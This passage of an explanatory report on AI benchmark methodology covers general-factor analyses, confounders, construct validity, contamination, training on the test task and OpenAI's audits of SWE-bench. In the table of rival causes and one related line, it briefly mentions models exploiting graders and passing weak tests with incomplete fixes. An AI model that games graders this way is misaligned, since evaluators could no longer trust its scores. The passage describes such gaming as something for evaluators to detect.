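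The share of variance also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch's analysis included tests of video understanding, computer use and managing a factory in a video game, which probably have less in common than Krakauer's five text-based exams. The statistical methods differ too. Ilić and Gignac used a factor model that sets aside the noise specific to each benchmark, while principal component analysis counts all the variation. When scores are missing, dropping incomplete models leaves mostly famous ones, and filling in scores from similar models can raise or lower the share. A share of variance therefore describes one collection of models and tests, and a difference between two studies isn't evidence that AI models have become more or less general.

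### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch's analysis describes two possible worlds that would produce similar tables of benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

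The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialized systems on many language tasks.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that overlap between the tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 80 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about $64/80 = 0.8$, even though no general ability exists. Language models could resemble this case, since developers train them on overlapping collections of text covering thousands of subjects.

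Release date and training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) complicate the question further. A newer model usually has better data, better methods and more compute. These factors are confounders because they can raise two scores without either ability helping the other. Release date only stands in for whatever changed over time, but compute can itself improve a model. If more compute raised every score without any separate work, that would look much like the deep world.

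An evaluator can estimate missing benchmark scores without knowing why scores correlate, as long as the correlation persists. If scores rise together only because developers happen to work on several abilities at once, the correlation could break as soon as a developer stopped working on one of them, and the evaluator couldn't predict this from older scores.

### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch's analysis found one more component after the first that was larger than nearly all those in random data of the same shape, but only by a small margin. Models rank high on it if they do better than their general level on office work, computer use and the factory game, and worse on video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the post calls the component "Claudiness".

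The post treats this as some evidence for the contingent world, though not very strong evidence. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other multi-step work, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be better evidence, because they would need less of it in the deep world, though that isn't decisive because training on specialized tasks might also improve other abilities. Epoch's way of filling in blanks is another reason for caution. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its filled-in scores will reflect their strengths and weaknesses, which would make the family look more distinctive.

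A natural next step is to give each model more than one ability. With two, the ECI's equation becomes

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_{b1}C_{m1} + \alpha_{b2}C_{m2} - \delta_b\big),$$

where $\alpha_{b1}$ and $\alpha_{b2}$ show how much benchmark $b$ depends on each ability and $\delta_b$ sets its difficulty. This version can represent profiles that a single number can't. For example, many people can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI but not the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while for years language models had the opposite profile.

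Identifying more abilities won't tell us why scores rise together, however, because the scores don't determine what the abilities are. Suppose a model has a coding ability of 60 and a mathematics ability of 50. We could equally describe it as having a general level of 55 and a lean toward coding of 5, and the predicted scores would be identical. Principal component analysis chooses the direction in which models vary most. If coding and mathematics rise together for any reason, that direction will be the general level.

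Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance which benchmarks belong to which ability, as Epoch does in its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Ilić and Gignac tried this with categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to Kearns, those categories didn't fit the scores acceptably, and the statistical model that did fit had one general factor and one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Estimating more abilities also requires more data. The ECI accepts AI models with four usable scores, and estimating four abilities for such a model would involve as many unknowns as scores.

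### Holding the release date fixed

Partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities would agree if a third didn't vary. For benchmarks $x$ and $y$ and release date $z$, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.85 and that each correlates with release date at 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) With date held fixed, the correlation is

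$$\frac{0.85-0.9\times0.9}{1-0.9^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.19} \approx 0.21.$$

A single general ability could produce the same three correlations, so they don't show that the benchmarks have little in common apart from both improving over time. If each score correlates with that ability at 0.92, and the ability correlates with date at 0.98 because developers keep improving it, the benchmarks will correlate with each other at $0.92^2 \approx 0.85$ and with date at $0.92 \times 0.98 \approx 0.90$. Holding date fixed removes nearly all the variation in the ability, so the correlation between the benchmarks falls to about 0.2, even though the ability is the only reason the scores agree.

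An adjustment can also remove too little. Models released in the same month vary widely in size, so even after adjusting for release date, differences in size may still make scores rise together. And an adjustment can create a pattern that wasn't there. Suppose coding and mathematics abilities are unrelated, but companies release a model only if it is good at at least one of them. Every released model that is weak at coding will then be strong at mathematics, and anyone who studies only released models will see a trade-off between the two.

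Krakauer made this kind of adjustment with the 19 models' real scores on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept each model's distance above or below the line. Date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend over time removed, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%.

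So steady improvement over time can't explain the whole pattern. Krakauer treats the 77% as genuine shared structure, but this is right only if progress followed a straight line and nothing else moved the scores together. Model size could have moved them together, but Krakauer adjusted only for date and had parameter counts (how many numbers a model learns in training) for only 13 of the 39 models in the full collection.

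The "fall" in the title comes from comparing groups of models released close together. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the next six months, and 64% for four later ones. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialize. With so few models, the drop could also plausibly be due to chance. A correlation of 0.90 measured on eight models has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. Saturation could also explain the drop, because the later models scored closer together on tests like MMLU and GSM8K, and a narrower range reduces the share even if one ability still drives every score. Krakauer also checked for a second factor against randomly shuffled data but couldn't confirm one in any group, and the group of four was too small to run the check.

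Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores, found that the remainders correlated at −0.24 on average, and took this as a sign that models trade one ability for another. But most of this result follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by the others. If the remainders varied equally on all five benchmarks, their average correlation would be $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$ whether or not models trade abilities.

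The date-adjusted scores don't have this problem, and they show some grouping. GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval but at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond, while MATH correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond. This supports a general factor with some narrower abilities beneath it, at least for these 19 models.

### Model size as a common cause

Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 4,395 models on 19 of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model makes each capability depend on the number of parameters, $n_m$:

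$$C_{mk} = w_k\log n_m + \varepsilon_{mk}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the effect of size on capability $k$, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is the part of model $m$'s capability $k$ that size doesn't explain. The task scores then depend on the capabilities, guessing, and noise specific to each task. A standard factor model has no term for size, so if size raises every score, it can fit that pattern only by adding a general ability.

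Kearns reports that the new statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor models did, after accounting for complexity, and that the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than a method based on principal components. These results support the idea that an AI model's size is an important common influence on its scores, but Kearns says that the statistical model doesn't allow causal inference. A causal reading would require that nothing else affects both size and scores. Newer AI models have better training data as well as different sizes, and two with the same number of parameters can have trained on very different amounts of text.

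Earlier results suggest that size explains less than this. In Ilić and Gignac's study, it accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor, which implies a correlation of 0.5. The benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, and their average loading on the factor (roughly, their correlation with it) was 0.81. If size affected the scores only through the factor, a typical benchmark would correlate with size at about $0.81 \times 0.5 \approx 0.41$. Holding size fixed would then lower the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.73 to about 0.68. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.70 between size and its largest factor, but it had only 29 models.

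### Base models and a causal chain of capabilities

Many of the leaderboard's models are modified versions of a few base models, which have been through only the first and most expensive stage of training. Jin and colleagues treat the base model as the confounder. Two versions of a strong base model may score well on both reasoning and mathematics because of what they inherited from it, even if neither ability affects the other.

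Researchers identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the leaderboard and compared the main components of the benchmark scores across the eight most common bases. The components were nearly the same for five of the eight bases but not for the other three. Missing scores for versions of Qwen2.5-14B were easier to predict from other versions of the same base than from the whole leaderboard.

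Jin and colleagues then looked for cause and effect among the versions of each base, in three steps:

1. For each base, split the variation in scores into three statistically independent sources.
2. Look for three capabilities, defined by the same combinations of benchmark scores for every base, such that each depends only on its own source and on capabilities earlier in a fixed order.
3. Try every order and keep the one that fits best.

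For Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the best fit was a chain from general problem solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. The capabilities' names come from the benchmarks that best match them, such as IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions.

The chain shows cause and effect only under strong assumptions. Capabilities must affect scores and each other linearly and without feedback loops, and among versions of the same base model, nothing else may improve two capabilities at once. The last condition seems doubtful, since a team with better training data could improve both instruction following and mathematics. Jin and colleagues also left out a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, because the fit was best without it, and they limit their causal conclusions to the other four. They report on their project page (2025) that adding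 two smaller base models changed the first capability into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and measure its performance on others. If a shared ability explains why the scores rise together, the other scores should rise too. Jin and colleagues trained four base models on roughly 500 examples from IFEval. Here are the scores before and after training, in percent, with BIG-Bench Hard as the measure of general problem solving.

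| Base model | IFEval | MATH, hardest level | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 |

Jin and colleagues describe the improvement in mathematics as substantial, but it occurred only in the two Qwen models. Llama-3-8B, one of the four models in the causal chain, improved enormously on IFEval but not at all on MATH. Because the training examples came from IFEval itself, the IFEval scores may exaggerate how much better the models became at following instructions in general. Even the Qwen models may not have become better at mathematics, since Jin and colleagues point out that a model can score higher on MATH just by misreading fewer questions and putting its answers in the right format.

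Zhao and colleagues' experiment was clearer evidence against the deep explanation, because training on more program code improved programming but hurt mathematics. Some of the loss may have come from removing the text that the code replaced. A fairer test would add code without removing anything, and compare the result with a model given the same amount of extra training on general text.

Comparing models with the same release date and training compute would show whether scores still rise together without those two influences. None of these studies did this across many independently trained models. Krakauer's periods narrow the range of dates but mix large and small models, and Kearns adjusts for size but not date. Versions of one base model are a better comparison because they share nearly all their training compute, but they also share whatever general ability the base had, so any correlation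 among them reflects only what later training changed.

Epoch's analysis proposes testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. A model's general level should predict its score on such a benchmark well in the deep world and poorly in the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual for a model. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, comes close. Astra scored far higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness, but OpenAI had studied Sol's failures on the benchmark before releasing Astra, so the jump could come from general improvement or from attention to this benchmark. The analysis also suggests that benchmarks may attract more notice when the best models do badly on them. If so, a survey of well-known benchmarks would include too many on which general capability seems not to help.

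## Testing whether a score comes from the ability it is named after

A high score on a coding benchmark is good evidence of coding ability only if the model got it by writing good code. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and abilities like "reasoning" in AI models present the same problem.

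Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how well benchmark makers deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered the same list of questions about each.

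| Weakness | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84% |
| No comparison with other benchmarks of a similar ability | 65% |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 47% |
| Some items reused from existing benchmarks | 43% |
| Some items chosen because the data was easy to get | At least 27% |
| No definition of the ability | 22% |

Nearly half of the definitions the papers gave were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was only 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

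Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers: define the ability, control for other abilities that the items require, choose representative items, report the limits of reused data, check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyze the errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. Representative items matter because exam questions often have hidden regularities. AIME, a mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it would do on the same problems with larger numbers.

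A benchmark's validity also depends on what people claim its scores show. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they find its validity less clear when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

### Other causes of a high or low score

An evaluator can test a rival explanation by changing the benchmark in a way that would affect the score only if that explanation were right.

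| Score | Rival cause | Change to the test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Contamination | Write fresh items of the same kind | The score falls by more than it does for models that can't have seen the old items |
| High | Practice on the task format | Change the format, or give every model the same practice | The model's lead shrinks |
| High | A shortcut in the items | Remove the clue or block the route to the answer | The score falls |
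| High | Exploiting the grader | Have people or stricter tests grade the same answers again | Passes turn into failures |
| Low | Broken items | Have experts review the items that models fail | The score rises after repairs |
| Low | Misread instructions | Reword the instructions and allow retries when only the format is wrong | The score rises |

Shortcuts to a correct answer can be easy to miss. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects, whose saved history includes the human programmer's fix. A model that finds this history can copy the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says Epoch deletes everything in the history after the original bug report and blocks network access. Exploiting the grader is a separate problem, and how evaluators treat such attempts can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

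### Checking for contamination

*BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several ways that information about test items can reach a model. The training data may contain the items themselves, near-copies of them, or other material from the same source. A developer can also test many versions of a model on the same hidden items and keep the one that scores best, so that information leaks through the scores even though nobody trains on the items.

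Developers can search their training data for overlap with benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings, because a search for identical text misses paraphrased items. But it leaves out the reference answers, so it wouldn't detect training data that contained an answer without the question. Such a search also misses overlap in any training data it doesn't cover.

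Outsiders usually can't see the training data, but they can compare scores. In an invented example, a model trained after a benchmark's release scores 80% on its items and 60% on fresh ones. A model trained before the release scores 50% and 48%. The older model can't have trained on the published benchmark, so its two-point drop estimates how much harder the fresh items are. The excess gap is

$$(80-60)-(50-48) = 18 \text{ points}.$$

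If each set has 200 items, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 points, assuming pairing does not reduce it. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

The calculation assumes that any difference in difficulty between the old and fresh items affects both models' scores equally. Suppose that half of each set is easy and half is hard, and that the fresh hard items are much harder than the old hard ones. The older model solves all the old easy items, 96% of the fresh easy ones and none of the hard ones, so it scores 50% on the old set and 48% on the fresh set. The newer model solves every easy item, 60% of the old hard items and 20% of the fresh hard ones, so it scores 80% and 60%. The excess gap is again 18 points, even though there is no contamination.

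To guard against this, the evaluator should include an older model that is about as strong as the newer one. If none exists, the evaluator can use several older models of different strengths to check whether the gap grows with ability. The older models also must not have been trained on the benchmark's source material. This is hard to arrange for SWE-bench Verified because its bug fixes were public before the benchmark was made.

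### Practice on the test task

Comparing scores on old and fresh items can't detect practice that helps with both. If a developer trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from MMLU, the model may improve on MMLU and on any fresh questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term covers using knowledge about a test in any way during training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating, but it distorts comparisons when some developers do more of it than others.

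They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. For each benchmark they fitted

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $r$ is the score from guessing and $c_e$ is the point on the compute scale where scores start to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at the same compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

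Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice before retesting it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. To check the method, they also gave the practice only to copies of the older models, which produced a similar lead over the originals. Giving it to both groups removed the lead.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
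|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

No gap was statistically significant after equal practice. Contamination can't easily explain the newer models' original lead, because that lead depended on the question format. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the harness normally checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 12 points when the team listed the options and asked for a choice. On MMLU, which normally lists the options, the lead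 disappeared when the team stopped listing them. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

When models had equal practice, the gain since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Practice also affected emergence, in which models score near the guessing level until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. On MMLU, scores began to improve at about $10^{22}$ calculations without the added practice, but at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ after 64,000 practice examples, and they then rose more steadily with compute. A sudden jump in a benchmark score may therefore come partly from a model learning how to take the test.

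The adjusted scores are the right ones for choosing a base model to train further, since the buyer will add task-specific training anyway. They are less useful to someone who will use a model as it is, because that person benefits from the task-specific training the developer has already done, as long as it helps with the real task and not just the test format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same pattern on five harder benchmarks and with 36 models tuned for instructions or chat. Jin and colleagues' training experiment with IFEval also shows that a little practice can make a large difference. But neither study included a current frontier model, so it is still unclear whether the result holds for today's models. Finding out would require giving every model the same extra training and knowing how much compute each had already used, and leading developers seldom make both possible.

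### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified starts from a bug report. The model has to change the project's code, and it passes if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, three experts per task, to remove faulty ones. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

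OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required code details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

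One of the tasks asks for a program that draws diagrams of code to show type information. The tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution fails if it calls the function anything else.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests clearly accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones, and an audit that starts from failures is unlikely to find that flaw.

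OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some descriptions or fixes word for word, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

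GPT-5 had the answers when it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model could reproduce. Its audit therefore shows that all three models had seen parts of the benchmark, but not how many points this added to their scores.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Only those tasks were reviewed in more depth. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers,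 five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The two audits' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 34.1% is a share of all public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. As shares of the whole benchmark, the figures are at least 16.4% for Verified and 27% to 34% for Pro. These figures still don't show that Pro is worse, because the filter covered every Pro task, while the Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The Pro percentages also leave out any broken tasks among the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

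Models can still pass some "broken" tasks. If no model could pass the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, the highest possible score would be 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about 105 of them. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. For other tasks, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original fix. In February, OpenAI found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though they were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

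These flaws make the 80.3% hard to interpret as a level of ability. They explain less of the 57-point rise, because the same broken tasks were in the benchmark throughout. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, and OpenAI didn't name a replacement.

### Altered and novel items

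Altering a test item can show whether a model has learned how to solve it or has only learned the answer. A well-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper from Apple that tested models on variants of GSM8K problems. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further when a problem included an irrelevant detail. Many people took this as evidence that the models were matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning.

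A model may score lower on altered items because the changes made them harder in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. New numbers can make easy arithmetic hard, as they would on AIME, and an irrelevant detail adds a test of reading. An evaluator can remove the arithmetic difficulty by giving the model a calculator. The evaluator can also give both versions to people who have seen neither, to check whether the alteration makes the problem harder for them, though it may affect models differently.

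Success on an item is easier to interpret when the suspected shortcut would not work on it. In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the claim that language models only reuse superficial patterns in text in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages whose rules conflict with ordinary usage and gave no example sentences. A model that relied on familiar word patterns would tend to get these tasks wrong.

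The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and a Qwen model with and without extended thinking. One group of tasks tested whether models distinguished an instruction to use something from a mere mention of it. Another required translation into an invented language. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, most models followed most rules, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

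This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since copying common word patterns would not produce those answers. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand language as people do. Their results are preliminary and cover only some of the project's 14 rules. The failures are less informative than the successes, because these tasks are hard even for a system that understands the instructions.

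### Whether a capability claim needs a theory

To say that an altered item is harder "for unrelated reasons", an evaluator needs some idea of what belongs to the ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every interpretation of a score already relies on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. A plain average treats all items as equally informative. Item response theory gives more credit for success on hard items. Other theories from educational testing divide an ability into skills and specify which skills each item requires. In one of these,

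$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1-e & \text{if the model has every required skill} \\ g & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess. The problem $3+4-1$, for example, requires addition and subtraction. Suppose $e$ is 10%, $g$ is 20%, and a model gets 90% on addition problems but 20% on problems like this one. The theory implies that the model can't subtract. If the real trouble is reading longer expressions, the theory blames the wrong skill, because it doesn't include that one.

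Jo and Wilson found a similar effect with real scores. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and analyzed the results under four theories. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one theory attributed low scores on movie recommendations to weak social reasoning, while another also allowed for a lack of world knowledge. The second theory gave the models markedly higher social reasoning scores from the same answers.

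Jo and Wilson also describe two views that oppose their own. One is that benchmarks are engineering tools for fast development, so a simple average is good enough if it tracks performance in use. The other is that an evaluation should predict real outcomes, such as failures or user satisfaction, whether or not anyone can name the skills behind them. Jo and Wilson agree that performance in use is the final test, but they reply that even a practical tool involves assumptions about which variation is noise, and that people often reuse its scores to make broader claims.

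Whether an evaluator needs a theory of the ability being tested depends on the claim. A company that wants a model to sort its customers' emails needs results on a representative sample of those emails, and a theory of language understanding would add little. Someone who claims that the model is good at social reasoning has to say what social reasoning includes, or no result could count against the claim. Even for a specific use, a benchmark's correlation with useful work may weaken without warning if developers start training for the benchmark, and a theory can help an evaluator see why.

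Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card with each result. On it, they would explain what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory.

### Tests that developers can't see

One way to prevent contamination is to keep the test items secret. NIST (2026) has started a program, AI Technology Evaluation, that runs models on data their developers can't access. Outside organizations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model the same way. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The program launched in July with three tests and results from a single model. The tests involve quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

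Secrecy doesn't remove the other rival causes. A developer can still train a model on similar tasks, and hidden items can contain shortcuts or errors. Outsiders can't audit hidden items as OpenAI audited the SWE-bench tasks, so they have to rely on NIST and the data providers to find the faults.

Repeated submissions can also inflate a score. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this error, and testing the chosen version on new hidden items removes it.

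Even a clean score on a secret test applies only to the tasks in that test. NIST warns that its program has few datasets so far and that readers shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

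## Carrying a result over to new tasks and real work

A company deciding whether to use a model for real work often relies on studies by different people. For example, a developer might show that the model answers new test questions well, and someone else might show that reviewers catch most of a product's mistakes. The company then concludes that the finished work will be good. Reynolds points out that both studies can be sound and the conclusion still unsupported. The studies may differ in any of the five fields that describe a result: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome or the dates. Even if all five match, the second finding may be true on average but false for the systems that did best in the first study.

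### Two findings about legal research

Reynolds gives a hypothetical case. A model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant text. A law firm uses a product that searches a legal database and drafts memos, and the firm's lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the drafts. These two findings don't establish that the reviewed memos are nearly always right, because the product's search may miss a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow. Suppose this happens on 20% of requests. Nothing in the memo looks wrong, because the remaining citations are all real, and the lawyers aren't required to run their own search. A fifth of the final memos then have a serious defect, although both findings are still true.

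Neither study measured how often a memo omits a controlling case. The benchmark supplied the text, so it didn't test search, and the review study counted only invented citations. The 89% that comes from multiplying 90% by 99% therefore isn't the rate of anything the firm cares about. To measure omissions, the firm could have lawyers list the controlling cases for each request before they see the memo, and then also count the ones it omits.

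Companies that sell legal-research tools have made a similar leap. One company advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" because its product retrieved material from a legal database. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues published a test of such tools, following a plan they had registered in advance. By Reynolds's account, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated (made false or unsupported statements) on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These rates don't apply to other products or to later versions of the same ones, but a firm can use the results to decide which errors to look for.

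### When reviewers catch some systems' errors more often

Let $B$ be a system's benchmark result, $D$ the outcome of a draft and $Z$ the outcome after review. For systems and requests from one target population,

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,B)\,P(D=d\mid B).$$

For each possible draft outcome $d$, the formula multiplies the probability of $d$ given the benchmark result by the probability of the final outcome given both, then adds up the products. A study of benchmark scores and draft defects can supply $P(D\mid B)$. A study of review usually supplies only $P(Z\mid D)$, which is an average over systems. $P(Z\mid D)$ can replace $P(Z\mid D,B)$ if the benchmark result gives no further information about the final outcome once the draft outcome is known. Otherwise, the prediction is right only if the errors happen to cancel, and an evaluator can seldom know whether they do.

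In an invented example, two systems each write 1,000 drafts and the same lawyers review them all. Across both systems, the lawyers catch 430 of the 500 defective drafts, or 86%.

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Defective drafts that reviewers catch | 50 (50%) | 380 (95%) |
| Defects left, predicted from the 86% average | 14 (1.4%) | 56 (5.6%) |
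| Defects actually left | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |

The prediction ranks the systems in the wrong order. Checking the overall defect rate wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the predicted and actual totals are both 70 defects in 2,000 memos.

Reynolds suggests how this could happen. A strong system's errors may be more fluent, so reviewers trust them, or may consist mostly of omissions, which are hard to see. Suppose the lawyers in the example catch every invented citation and no omissions, whichever system wrote the draft. Then the high-scoring system had 50 defects of each kind, and the low-scoring one had 380 invented citations and 20 omissions. If the review study had reported a separate catch rate for each kind of defect, the firm could have predicted both final rates correctly. A later evaluator can make this correction only if the original researchers recorded the kinds of defect.

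### Predicting success from a task's demands

An evaluator can compare what a new task requires with what a model has shown it can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

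Each demand has a written scale from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. GPT-4o rated the questions. On a sample of them, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

To build a model's ability profile, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on all the questions and then did the following for each demand:

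1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level.
2. Work out the model's success rate at each level of the demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to those rates.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

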